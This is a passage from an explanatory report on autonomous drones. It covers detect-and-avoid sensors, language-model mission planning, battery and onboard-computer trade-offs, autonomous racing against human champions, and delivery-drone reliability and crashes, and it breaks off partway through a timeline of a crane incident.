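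Darkness alone is less of a problem. In *AsterNav* (2026), a drone built to fly in the dark avoided all obstacles in 43 of 45 runs.

Smoke scatters light, which hides obstacles from a camera and can make a lidar register a solid object where there is none. If the software ignores faint or short-lived readings, it may also discard those from a real wire, but if it keeps them all, it may treat the drone as surrounded by obstacles. The clouds of leaves in Helsinki posed a similar dilemma.

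### Other aircraft

Detect and avoid uses different sensors from obstacle avoidance because a drone has to detect other aircraft from much farther away. If a helicopter approaches the tower drone at 60 metres per second while the drone flies towards it at 10, the drone has to detect the helicopter 2.1 km away to get 30 seconds of warning. Stopping 10 metres short, as it would for an obstacle, would not help. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditor, covers four types of detect-and-avoid sensor.

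**Position broadcasts.** Many piloted aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their satellite position, height and speed at least once a second. A drone or its ground station can receive these broadcasts with a receiver called ADS-B In. One operator told GAO that its drones detect such aircraft a few miles away. A helicopter 3 miles (4.8 km) away would typically take more than a minute to reach the drone. By December 2025 the FAA had approved over 1,000 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and most relied on ADS-B In.

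ADS-B broadcasts do not carry well around hills at low altitude, where small drones fly. US rules also generally bar drones from transmitting ADS-B, partly because so many of them could overload the frequency, so two drones can't find each other this way. The broadcast positions come from satellite navigation, so jamming or spoofing can affect them as well as the drone's own navigation.

Cameras can look for any aircraft, whether or not it transmits. But a fuselage 2 metres wide, seen head-on at 2.1 km, covers only about 2.4 pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide that spans 90 degrees. Clouds can interfere, and one person GAO interviewed said cameras have trouble telling aircraft from birds.

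**Microphones.** Different propellers make different sounds, so software can compare the sound a microphone picks up with a library of recordings and estimate where it is coming from. This works best in quiet, remote places, because wind and traffic noise mask the sound of aircraft. Sound also takes about six seconds to travel 2.1 km, and an approaching helicopter can get about 370 metres closer in that time. One company has FAA approval to combine microphones with ADS-B In, and its drones avoid the aircraft they detect without waiting for a pilot.

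Ground radar works day and night, but the sets can have a short range and are hard to move. A radar at the take-off point would have to reach about 5 km to give the tower drone 30 seconds of warning at the far end of its flight.

An aircraft that broadcasts nothing is the hardest to avoid, because the drone has to detect it with its own sensors. Such aircraft are common near the ground. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power a transmitter, some crop dusters and helicopters fly only where the rules don't require one, and police and military aircraft may have permission to switch theirs off. Software that looks for movement in the camera's picture can also miss an aircraft on a collision course. When both aircraft fly at steady speeds, the other one stays in the same direction as seen from the drone, so it appears to grow, slowly at first, without moving across the picture.

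The private-flying groups that GAO interviewed want drones to carry ADS-B In plus a second sensor. Drone companies object to the weight, and one argued that a heavier drone would do more damage in a collision. That is true, but the overall effect on safety also depends on how many collisions the sensor would prevent, which GAO's interviews don't show. Changing who must give way doesn't solve the detection problem either. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that a proposed US rule would make some aircraft that don't broadcast their position yield to drones, but their pilots would first have to spot a machine half a metre across.

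The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, to eventually share their positions electronically. GAO found that the FAA had not specified who would do what, or by when, to establish two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

### Missions in words and pictures

The systems described so far need someone to give them a goal, usually as coordinates. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) used a photograph instead. Its network flew a quadcopter to the photograph's viewpoint in 84% of 25 indoor flights, starting about 3 metres away on average, even though 31% of the video frames were lost. The network ran on a powerful graphics card on the ground, so the drone could not have continued without its radio link.

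A language model lets the operator describe the goal in words, such as "photograph every insulator on the north side, then come home". The model can turn the request into waypoints, camera angles and calls to the autopilot's existing functions. A vision-language model also takes in images, so it can identify objects, which a map of occupied cubes can't do. It could report that the object under the tower is a person, or that the insulators are in shadow and the pictures will be useless. The tower drone's operator has to make both judgements from a tablet 3 km away.

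Language models are far too slow to fly the aircraft. If one takes a second to answer, PX4's innermost control loop makes 800 corrections in that time. Even for avoiding obstacles, a one-second delay would force the drone to fly much more slowly. A faster model would still be a poor substitute for a control loop, because a control loop must always give a predictable answer on time, and a language model's answer can change with the wording of the question.

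The language model should propose a plan, and conventional software should check it against height limits, forbidden areas and the remaining battery before the autopilot flies it. Those checks would reject a route through a hillside but not a flyable route to the wrong tower.

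## Battery, weight and onboard computing power

Lidars, cameras and the processors that interpret their data let a drone find its own way, but the drone uses energy to lift them as well as to run them. A multirotor stays up by pushing air downwards, so it needs more power throughout the flight to carry any added weight. A car uses almost no extra energy to carry a computer, because the road supports the weight.

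### The power needed to hover

A hovering multirotor needs roughly this much electrical power:

P = (m × g)^1.5 / (η × √(2 × ρ × A))

- P is the power in watts.
- m is the mass of the whole aircraft in kilograms, including the battery.
- g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
- η (eta) is the efficiency, the fraction of the electrical power that ends up pushing air down.
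- ρ (rho) is the density of the air, about 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level.
- A is the total area of the circles that the propellers sweep, in square metres.

*Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) uses a version of this formula, which comes from helicopter theory. The thrust has to equal the aircraft's weight, m × g. To produce that thrust, the propellers have to draw air through at a speed of √(m × g / (2 × ρ × A)). Power is force times speed, so P is the thrust times this speed, divided by the efficiency.

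Suppose the 1 kg tower drone has four propellers of 0.12 metres radius, an efficiency of 0.5 and a 60 watt-hour (Wh) battery, of which it can use 80%. When it hovers, air moves through the propellers at 4.7 metres per second and the drone uses about 92 W, so the usable 48 Wh lasts about 31 minutes. The table shows what happens when the operator adds a computer that weighs 100 grams and draws 15 W, and how much of the lost flight time comes from the added weight and how much from the power draw.

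| Illustrative drone | Power | Hover time |
|---|---|---|
| No extra computer | 92 W | 31 min |
| 100 g of extra weight only | 106 W | 27 min |
| 15 W of extra electricity only | 107 W | 27 min |
| Both | 121 W | 24 min |

Carrying an onboard computer takes almost as much power as running it. A drone that weighs 10% more needs 15% more power to fly. At a weight near 1 kg, each extra gram takes about 0.14 W, so carrying 7 grams takes about as much power as running a one-watt chip. The drone can switch the computer off when it isn't needed, but it carries the weight for the whole flight.

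An efficiency of 0.5 is slightly generous for a drone of this size. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza assume 0.6 for the propellers and 0.75 for the motors, which multiply to 0.45 and would cut the 31 minutes to 28. Larger drones can be more efficient. DJI's Matrice 400, an industrial quadcopter, weighs 10.67 kg with a camera and hovers for 53 minutes on 977 Wh, an average of about 1,106 W. With its 25-inch propellers, that gives an efficiency of about 0.55, even though the battery also powers the camera and electronics.

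Doubling the propellers' radius quadruples their swept area A and halves the required power P, if the aircraft's weight stays the same. The weight usually increases, though, because larger propellers need longer arms and stronger motors. Larger propellers also change speed more slowly, which makes the aircraft harder to stabilise.

### Batteries and endurance

DJI's Mavic 4 Pro camera drone weighs 1,063 grams. Its 332-gram battery holds 95.3 Wh, or 287 Wh per kilogram. The drone can hover for 45 minutes or fly for 51 minutes at 9 metres per second. Slow forward flight takes less power than hovering because air flowing across the propellers gives them extra lift. The Matrice 400 can fly for 59 minutes. Its battery holds less energy per kilogram, 207 Wh, and makes up nearly half the weight of the aircraft without a camera.

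DJI gives these times for flights without wind, from a full battery to an empty one. If the operator keeps 20% in reserve, the Mavic can hover for 36 minutes instead of 45.

Prototypes can stay up much longer. Guinness World Records' *Longest duration flight of an electrically powered prototype multirotor/drone* lists a flight of 3 hours, 11 minutes and 54 seconds in July 2025 by a 5 to 20 kg aircraft from the Californian company SiFly. According to Daleo's *SiFly Shatters Drone Endurance Record*, the company achieved this by devoting much of the aircraft's weight to the battery and developing a new propeller system.

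Adding battery capacity brings diminishing returns. Suppose the illustrative drone's battery weighs 250 grams and the operator adds a second one. The drone now weighs 1.25 kg and needs 129 W, so doubling the energy raises flight time from 31 minutes to 45, an increase of only 43%. The formula gives the longest flight time when the battery makes up two thirds of the total weight. Real drones reach the limit sooner because they also need stronger motors and frames to carry a heavier battery. The larger battery for DJI's Mini 4 Pro raises its flight time from 34 to 45 minutes but lowers its maximum take-off altitude from 4,000 to 3,000 metres. DJI tells owners not to attach anything else while using it.

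Better cells can lengthen a flight without adding weight because they store more energy per kilogram. Amprius, a US battery maker, sells lithium-ion cells with up to 450 Wh/kg. *Amprius Targets Longer Drone Flights With New 500 Wh/kg Battery Cell* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the company planned to start selling a 500 Wh/kg cell in the last quarter of 2026. Earlier Amprius cells had reached that figure but never went into volume production. Replacing a 287 Wh/kg battery with a 500 Wh/kg one of the same weight would in theory lengthen a flight by 74%, but the real gain would be smaller because the figure for the cell leaves out the battery's casing, wiring and electronics.

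The new cell delivers its 500 Wh at a rate that would empty it in an hour, and Amprius designed it mainly for fixed-wing aircraft that draw power slowly. Hovering drains the Mavic's battery at about 1.3 times that rate and the battery of the illustrative drone, with its extra computer, at twice that rate. Climbs and gusts require more power. The cell may therefore suit an efficient multirotor but not a heavily loaded one.

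Batteries also limit delivery drones. Matternet's M2 carries up to 2 kg as far as 20 km on one charge, according to The Next Web's *Amprius and Matternet partner to bring silicon anode batteries to drone delivery*, which calls the battery the industry's main bottleneck.

### What onboard computers weigh and draw

Makers of embedded computers usually advertise speed in TOPS, or trillions of simple operations a second. ModalAI's VOXL 2 combines an autopilot and a computer for neural networks on one 16-gram board. NVIDIA's Jetson range includes the Thor modules, which at their highest setting draw more power than the whole illustrative drone. DJI makes the Manifold 3, an add-on computer for its industrial drones. The table's last column applies the hover formula to the illustrative drone, which lasts 31 minutes without an extra computer.

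| Computer | Weight | Power | Advertised speed | Hover time at the power shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOXL 2 | 16 g | 0.1–7 W | 15 TOPS | 28 min at 7 W |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Not counted | 7–25 W | Up to 67 TOPS | 29 min at 7 W, 25 min at 25 W |
| Manifold 3 | 120 g | Up to 33 W | Up to 100 TOPS | 20 min at 33 W |
| Jetson Thor | Not counted | 40–130 W | Up to 2,070 trillion operations a second at very low precision | 22 min at 40 W, 13 min at 130 W |

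These speeds are only a rough guide. Manufacturers count operations of different precision, DJI's figure also assumes a network in which many of the numbers are zero, and a drone's software rarely uses the chip's full capacity.

The same computer reduces flight time much less on a large drone. At full power, the Manifold 3 takes 11 minutes off the illustrative drone's 31-minute flight time but, by the same calculation, only about two and a half minutes off the Matrice 400's 53.

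Heat also limits onboard computing power. DJI says the Manifold 3 can draw up to 33 W in direct sunlight at 40 °C, but less in hotter air. A drone whose safe speed depends on quick decisions may therefore have to fly more slowly on a very hot day.

### When a faster computer makes a slower drone

*Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022) presents F-1, a design model that links computing speed to safe flight speed, and Skyline, a web tool that runs it. The designer enters the sensor's range and frame rate, the computer's speed and power, and the aircraft's weight and thrust. F-1 first finds the slowest of the three stages of sensing, computing and control, because this limits how many decisions the drone can make each second. It next estimates how hard the drone can accelerate with everything on board, including the computer's heatsink, and then puts both results into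 the stopping formula from the previous section.

The safe speed rises steeply with the decision rate at first, then levels off. In one of the paper's examples, a very agile drone can see 10 metres ahead and brake at 50 metres per second squared. By the formula, its safe speed is 9 metres per second with one decision a second, 27 with ten, 31 with a hundred and still below 32 with a thousand. Beyond the bend in the curve, which the paper calls the knee point, a faster computer adds almost nothing to the safe speed, and if it is also heavier, it makes the drone slower.

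The paper compares two computers on a DJI Spark, an older drone that weighs about 300 grams. Both run DroNet, a neural network that steers directly from camera images. An Intel computer weighing 47 grams processes 150 images a second. An NVIDIA computer processes 230, but it weighs 280 grams and needs a 162-gram heatsink, and the added weight lowers the drone's safe speed below what it reaches with the Intel computer. Halving the NVIDIA computer's power to 15 W would halve the heatsink's weight and raise the safe speed by 75%.

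Fitting the NVIDIA computer to the Spark is a thought experiment, because the computer and its heatsink weigh more than the drone. F-1's heatsink estimate also looks too high for current equipment. It allows 162 grams for a 30 W heatsink alone, while the whole Manifold 3 weighs 120 grams and can draw 33 W.

Adding a second computer for safety also reduces how fast a drone can safely fly. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that a backup computer to check the first would cut the safe speed of the AscTec Pelican, a larger research drone, by 33%. They suggest using two slower, lighter computers, since the original was several times faster than the drone needed.

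On the same drone, software that builds a map and plans a route made only 1.1 decisions a second, which limited the drone to 2.3 metres per second. The software would have had to run 39 times faster to reach the knee point, so both more computing power and better software would help. Guan and colleagues' map-based planner, described in the previous section, already makes 100 decisions a second, though on a laptop-class processor.

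Krishnan and colleagues tested the F-1 model with four drones built on the same frame but with different computers and weights. Each drone flew towards an obstacle position 3 metres away and had to stop before reaching it, five times at each speed. For the lightest drone, the model predicted a safe speed of 2.13 metres per second. In flight, the drone always stopped in time at 1.9 metres per second but overran in two of five attempts at 2. Across the four drones, the predicted safe speed was 5.1 to 9.5% too high.

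These flights tested braking more than computing. The software was given the stopping point, so the drone didn't have to detect anything, and it always made ten decisions a second. The flattening of the curve at higher decision rates is therefore a prediction of the formula that the flights didn't test.

The drones also weighed nearly as much as their motors could lift. Each drone had four motors, rated at about 435 grams of thrust apiece, or 1,740 grams in total, and the lightest drone weighed 1,620 grams. An extra 50 grams used up nearly half of the 120 grams of spare thrust and cut the predicted safe speed from 2.13 to 1.58 metres per second, a fall of 26%. The paper's figure of 35% comes from dividing by the lower speed. The heaviest drone is listed at 1,830 grams, more than its motors could lift, so at least one of the listed figures must be wrong. A drone with plenty of spare thrust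 would lose much less speed from an extra 50 grams.

F-1 probably underestimates reaction time as well. If sensing, computing and control each take 20 milliseconds and run at the same time on successive images, the drone makes 50 decisions a second. But each image still has to pass through all three stages, so the drone takes 60 milliseconds to react to a new obstacle, not 20.

A heavier computer can still be worth carrying, because speed and flight time together determine how far the drone gets. Suppose the illustrative drone can see 5 metres ahead and brake at 5 metres per second squared. If it takes a full second to react, its safe speed is 3.7 metres per second and it covers about 7 km in 31 minutes. The 100-gram computer shortens the flight to 24 minutes, but if it cuts the reaction time to 0.1 seconds, the drone can fly at 6.6 metres per second and cover more than 9 km. If the drone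 could already react in 0.1 seconds, the same computer would reduce its range from 12 km to about 10, even if it made the reaction ten times faster. (This assumes that cruising takes as much power as hovering and ignores the effect of the extra weight on braking.)

### Neural networks on a 27-gram drone

The smallest drones can't carry any of the computers in the table. Even a camera is a heavy load for them. Zango and Lan cite a 20-gram flapping-wing aircraft from 2014 whose stereo vision system accounted for 4 of those grams.

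Much recent work uses the Crazyflie, a commercially available research quadcopter that weighs 27 grams and is 10 cm across. A microcontroller handles flight control, while an add-on board carries a small greyscale camera and GAP8, a low-power chip that runs the neural networks (*Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs*, 2026). GAP8 has eight main computing cores running at up to 175 MHz and half a megabyte of working memory, backed by 8 megabytes on a separate chip (*BlankSkip*, 2026). The half megabyte would hold only six uncompressed images from the camera.

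PULP-DroNet, an early success published in 2019, ran DroNet at six images a second on 64 milliwatts. Krishnan and colleagues calculated that a comparable small drone would need to make 26 decisions a second to reach its highest safe speed. They also examined Navion, a chip that estimates a drone's motion from camera images 172 times a second on 2 milliwatts. The drone would still need other processors to build a map and plan a route, and the whole chain would take 810 milliseconds, so speeding up motion estimation alone would hardly help.

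Newer networks run much faster on GAP8. *A Map-free Deep Learning-based Framework for Gate-to-Gate Monocular Visual Navigation* (2025) describes a Crazyflie that flies from one gate to the next using a single camera and no map. It reports that one network processes 48 images a second, and another, which researchers first developed to locate a second small drone in flight, processes 39. The slower network does less than a third as many calculations per image as the faster one, so calculation counts are a poor predictor of speed.

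BlankSkip reduces computation by letting an object detector stop early when an image contains nothing of interest. The saving is greatest when the drone is searching a large empty area and shrinks as more images contain objects.

In *Tiny-DroNeRF* (2026), a Crazyflie trains a neural network during its mission instead of only running one. The network learns a three-dimensional model of a scene from the drone's own images. Training runs on the newer GAP9 chip and uses an average of 60 milliwatts. The chip's neural-network accelerator is designed to run trained networks using whole-number arithmetic, so it is poorly suited to training, which needs fractions.

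The electricity used for computing hardly constrains these drones. The 350 milliamp-hour battery holds about 1.3 Wh. If the drone emptied it in ten minutes, it would draw nearly 8 W on average, and the chip would use less than 1% of that. One extra gram of equipment would raise the hover power by more than 5%, or about 0.4 W, which is several times what the chip uses.

Memory limits what the drone can do. A small language model with a billion parameters takes about 500 megabytes at four bits per parameter, over 60 times what the separate memory chip holds. A 27-gram drone can follow gates or spot a known type of object, but it can't work out what to do from a written request without help from a larger computer.

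### Enough energy to get home

The energy on board doesn't all reach the motors. A battery has internal resistance, which lowers its voltage when current flows. Motors need a certain power, and power is voltage times current, so a lower voltage makes them draw more current, which lowers the voltage again. If V₀ is a cell's voltage at rest, R its resistance and P the power it has to supply, the voltage settles at

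V = (V₀ + √(V₀² − 4RP)) / 2

Suppose the illustrative drone's battery has four cells, each supplying 23 W in a hover. A warm, fairly new cell with a resting voltage of 3.7 V and a resistance of 0.02 ohms delivers 3.57 V. A cold, worn and nearly empty cell with a resting voltage of 3.5 V and a resistance of 0.06 ohms might deliver only 3.05 V. If a climb takes 40 W per cell, its voltage drops to 2.56 V, well below the 3 V or so at which a drone normally treats a lithium cell as empty. The drone can still hover but can't safely climb to its return height. The weak cell can't supply more than about 51 W at any voltage.

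Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's battery model includes a term for changes that take time to develop. It predicts cell voltage with an average error of 1.3%, even when the load varies. The older Peukert model estimates a battery's capacity at a fixed rate of discharge, and it becomes unreliable at the high rates that multirotors need.

Cold also reduces the available energy. Amprius (2024) reports that one of its silicon cells delivers about 80% of its energy at −20 °C. With the same loss, the illustrative drone would hover for 25 minutes instead of 31. DJI rates the Mavic 4 Pro only down to −10 °C. The Matrice 400 can fly at −20 °C and has a battery heater, which uses energy if it runs on the battery in flight.

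Batteries wear out too. DJI rates the Matrice 400's battery for 400 charging cycles. A drone that flies from a box six times a day with only one battery would reach that limit in about ten weeks. Amprius says a cell kept 90% of its capacity after 1,200 cycles in a test for passenger aircraft, but each cycle used only about 60% of the cell's energy. An old battery has less capacity and more resistance, so software that assumes a new one will overestimate how far the drone can fly.

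Wind can matter more than cold or age. To get home over a distance D at airspeed v against a headwind w, the drone has to leave while it still has

energy to leave with = P × D / (v − w) + reserve

The table gives the lowest battery charge at which the illustrative drone can leave a tower 3 km away and still land with 20% left. The drone flies at an airspeed of 10 metres per second, and cruising is assumed to take as much power as hovering.

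| Headwind on the way home | Without the extra computer | With the extra computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 37% |
| 5 m/s | 46% | 54% |
| 8 m/s | 84% | 104%, so it can't make the trip |

A fixed low-battery warning at 30% would come too late in every case. In the strongest wind, the drone without the extra computer would arrive with 93% of its charge and have to leave in less than three and a half minutes.

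Flying home faster can save energy in a headwind. The Mavic 4 Pro has a maximum range of 41 km at 15 metres per second, or about 46 minutes of flight, so flying at that speed takes about as much power as hovering. If the illustrative drone could also fly that fast on about the same power as hovering, it would get home against the 8 metre per second wind in about seven minutes instead of 25 and use 18% of its battery instead of 64%. A drone that always returns at one preset speed can therefore run out of energy on a trip it could have completed by flying faster.

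To predict the remaining range, the software has to estimate the energy left in the battery, the wind, and the power needed for each part of the route, then keep updating the result. *Nested Power Models for Multirotor Propulsion* (2026) describes some models that fit power to measurements from earlier flights and others that calculate it from thrust, speed and climb rate. According to the paper, a model can predict the total energy accurately even if its breakdown of what uses the power from moment to moment is wrong. For example, a model that overestimates the power needed for cruising and underestimates the power needed for climbing could be accurate for an ordinary inspection flight but not for a return that begins with a long climb.

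The battery reserve has to cover errors in the predicted power as well as surprises such as a blocked landing site, so a sensible reserve depends on the day and the route. On a calm flight over open fields, 20% may be plenty. On a return flight that uses 64% of the battery, an error of a third in the predicted power would use up the entire reserve.

A hovering drone uses energy while it waits, unlike a stopped car. The illustrative drone uses nearly 8% of its battery if it hovers for three minutes waiting for a person to reply, or 10% with the extra computer. Hovering for ten seconds while a language model produces an answer uses less than half a percent, so a slow model is practical if the drone doesn't need many answers.

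### Moving the computing to the ground

A drone can send its sensor data to a computer on the ground and receive decisions back. The ground computer can weigh as much and use as much power as the operator likes. If the illustrative drone could fly without its 100-gram computer, it would regain most of the roughly seven minutes of flight time it lost, though any extra radio transmission would use some of the energy saved.

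Offloading computation to a remote computer requires a radio link that can carry the data. *NanoCockpit* (2026) presents a software framework that lets the Crazyflie drone stream images, processed results or both. An uncompressed greyscale image of 320 by 240 pixels takes 77 kilobytes, so sending 30 a second requires about 18 megabits per second, while the Wi-Fi chip on the Tiny-DroNeRF drone can send at most 15. The position of an object in the image takes only a few bytes. Even a small onboard chip can therefore make offloading more practical by processing the images and sending only the results.

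Network delay lowers a drone's safe speed only slightly. On the public 5G network that Mehmood and colleagues tested, sending a video frame down and a command back up took about 127 milliseconds on average. Adding this to a reaction time of 0.1 seconds lowers the safe speed from 6.6 to 6.0 metres per second for a drone that can see 5 metres ahead. Interruptions lower it much more. If the ground computer did all the obstacle avoidance and the drone had to survive a one-second gap in the connection at any moment, it could fly no faster than about 3.5 metres per second.

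If the drone loses its link to the ground computer for long, it has to fly home alone, so all the software it needs for the return must be on board. The ground computer can do work that can wait, such as searching photographs for cracks, improving a map or turning a written request into a route. If the link fails during this work, the operator loses time or has to repeat the flight, but the drone can still get home.

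## What tests and fleets show about reliability

Autonomous drones have beaten champion pilots in races, and others deliver shopping every day. A race shows how well a drone can fly at its best, but the winner may have crashed many times in practice. Someone living under a delivery route would rather know how often ordinary flights go wrong, but there is much less evidence about that.

### Racing against champions

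*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human world champions using only its own sensors and computer. In a 2019 competition, the two best autonomous teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Before Swift, other drones came close to expert pilots, but they got their position from a motion-capture system around the track.

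Swift works out its position in separate stages and leaves the steering to a neural network:

1. Visual-inertial odometry estimates the drone's motion, with some drift.
2. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera images, and software uses a map of the track to calculate the drone's position from them.
3. A Kalman filter combines the two estimates.
4. A small neural network converts the result into a thrust and rates of rotation, which are also what a human racing pilot commands.

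The steering network learned by trial and error in simulation, earning rewards for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. A network trained only in an idealised simulation flies a real drone poorly, so the researchers recorded flights on the real track, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those differences to the simulation for further training.

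The track had seven gates and was 75 metres long, and each race lasted three laps. Three champions practised on it for a week, then raced against Swift, using drones of the same weight, shape and propulsion.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP world cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |
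| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. Of its ten losses, two came from being slower, four from hitting a gate and four from colliding with its opponent. It therefore lost about a third of all its races to collisions, though no race was longer than 225 metres. The pilots may have caused some of the collisions between drones. Swift had no information about where its opponent was and always flew for the fastest expected time, while a pilot with a clear lead could slow down and take fewer risks.

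Swift took 40 milliseconds (ms) to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. At 25 metres per second, a drone travels 1 metre in 40 ms and 5.5 metres in 220 ms. Swift also took off an average of 120 ms before the pilots at the start signal. The pilots' camera provided 120 images a second, compared with 30 for Swift's, but the pilots could not feel the accelerations that Swift's inertial sensors measured.

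Reaction time explains only part of Swift's advantage. Swift was slower than the pilots on some parts of the track and gained most in sharp turns, where it flew a tighter line. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots plan only about one gate ahead, while Swift's training rewarded it for speed over a longer stretch.

The human pilots were far more robust than Swift. They could crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. They also coped with changes in lighting, whereas Swift could fail if the track looked different from how it had looked during training.

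### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won the A2RL championship in Abu Dhabi. It beat 13 other AI teams and then the human finalists in a knockout, reaching 95.8 km/h, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, the winning laboratory's own account, adds that the defeated pilots included three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. The control software grew out of work at the European Space Agency a few years earlier, according to ESA (2025).

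This was a harder test than Swift's in one respect, because the organisers designed the drone and gave it a single forward camera. But the teams received track maps and training data in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page from MRS, one of the competing teams.

The result was reversed at the next championship, in January 2026, when the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, in a best-of-nine final. The autonomous drones again had one forward camera and an inertial unit, with no satellite positioning or lidar (DroneDJ, 2026). TII Racing had set the fastest autonomous lap, at about 12 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), published by the institute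 itself, describes Kim waiting for the drone to make a mistake and taking his chance when it did. Delft's laboratory won the event for several autonomous drones flying at once, according to MEA Tech Watch's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

Two finals are too few to establish whether people or machines are faster. The conditions also favoured the machines. The gates stood still, and Swift's developers had mapped the track and recorded flights on it before the race. The Abu Dhabi races were indoors, away from wind and rain. No drone had to avoid passers-by or determine whether a garden was safe to descend into.

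### Away from a known course

The Helsinki forest flights by Karhunen and colleagues are a better guide to reliability in unfamiliar surroundings. Across both forests, their improved drone failed once every 600 metres at best at 1 metre per second, and at least once every 140 metres at 2 metres per second. Even at the lower rate, a drone would fail about ten times on the 6 km round trip to the tower.

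The tower drone would fly above the trees, where there is much less to hit, so its real failure rate should be far lower. But a short flight without a collision is weak evidence of reliability. One neural-network drone mentioned earlier flew 589 metres without a collision, but a drone that failed every 600 metres on average would have more than a one in three chance of flying that far without a failure.

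### A million deliveries

Delivery drones mostly avoid this problem by cruising above the obstacles on a planned route. The unfamiliar part comes at the customer's end.

Zipline, which began by delivering medical supplies, passed 2 million deliveries in January 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). That total includes years of flights by an earlier fixed-wing aircraft, so it is only partial evidence of the reliability of the hovering drone the company now uses for home delivery. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, Zipline and Uber set a target of a million drone deliveries a day by the end of 2029.

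Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company, has published different delivery totals. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026), a company presentation from May, reports over 800,000 commercial deliveries. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* reports "well over one million" safely completed deliveries. The total may have grown between the two, but the second figure leaves out flights that ended any other way.

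Amazon has published even less. Its drones passed 100 deliveries in 2023, and by November 2025 it had given no newer figure, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Its current model, the MK30, weighs about 78 lb (35 kg), according to an FAA document, and is too heavy to be a small drone. This section covers it because US investigators have documented its crashes in unusual detail.

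These aircraft handle failures differently. According to DroneXL, Zipline's home-delivery drone weighs 55 lb (25 kg) empty and carries a parachute. Wing's drones have no parachute, and the company relies on their low weight, at most about 11 kg at take-off. Amazon's MK30 also has no parachute, but looks for a clear spot and lands, which Amazon calls a safe contingent landing.

Inspection drones that work from a box on site are even harder to assess, because there seems to be no public count of their flights or crashes. The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026) lists seven certified drone airlines and more than 2,000 agricultural operators but gives no accident rates for any of them.

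### Landing at 66 metres

On 16 December 2024, an MK30 drone at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to its landing pad and began its descent. At 217 feet (66 metres), it switched off all six motors. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Ignoring air resistance, an object falling from 66 metres hits the ground after 3.7 seconds at about 130 km/h. Neither crash injured anyone.

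A drone that lands by itself must detect when it has touched down, because it has to stop its motors then and not before. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article, reports that the lidar on Amazon's MK30 drones gave false height readings, so the software registered the drones as being on the ground and shut down their propellers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause of one of the crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of its record at RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

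Accounts differ over the weather. Bloomberg reports that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. DroneDJ (2025) repeats this. According to FLYING, however, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both accounts identify the update as a cause.

The MK30's software was built on the false assumption that a height reading near zero meant contact with the ground. Amazon's previous model, the MK27, checked for contact with two metal prongs under its body that pushed in when the drone touched down. Its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) agreed. Amazon left the prongs off the MK30 because it drops packages from about 4 metres instead of landing in gardens.

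Amazon called the article misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. This is fair in general, since a switch can jam, but it isn't convincing for this failure, because under the two-out-of-three rule two working prongs would have outvoted a false lidar reading.

Amazon stopped its commercial flights in January 2025. It said the crashes weren't the main reason and that dust in Arizona could also disturb the height readings. The FAA approved changes on 12 March, including some to the height sensing, and flights resumed in the spring. Amazon says the drone now combines several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it has not explained how.

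The timing of the crashes is as important as the cause, because two drones with the same software can easily make the same rare mistake within four minutes, while two pilots are unlikely to. This bad update caused crashes on a test range, but another could bring down much of a fleet on the same morning.

### A cart, a crane and some cables

In February 2025, Amazon tested the contingent landing. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes an MK30 hovering over a delivery spot where testers had placed a cart. An employee flew another drone above the MK30, which detected it and descended into the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, then rose again without a command, started to oscillate and crashed.

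The drone hit a cart while avoiding another aircraft, a real case of two functions interfering with each other. The NTSB blamed the drone's failure to keep clear of the cart. In the same report, it classified the accident under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the drone had made the manoeuvre by itself. Counting pilot errors from such labels will therefore give the wrong total.

The unmapped crane described in the opening section was in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. The times below come from the investigators' records for the two drones involved, as reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025).

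| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30–08:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
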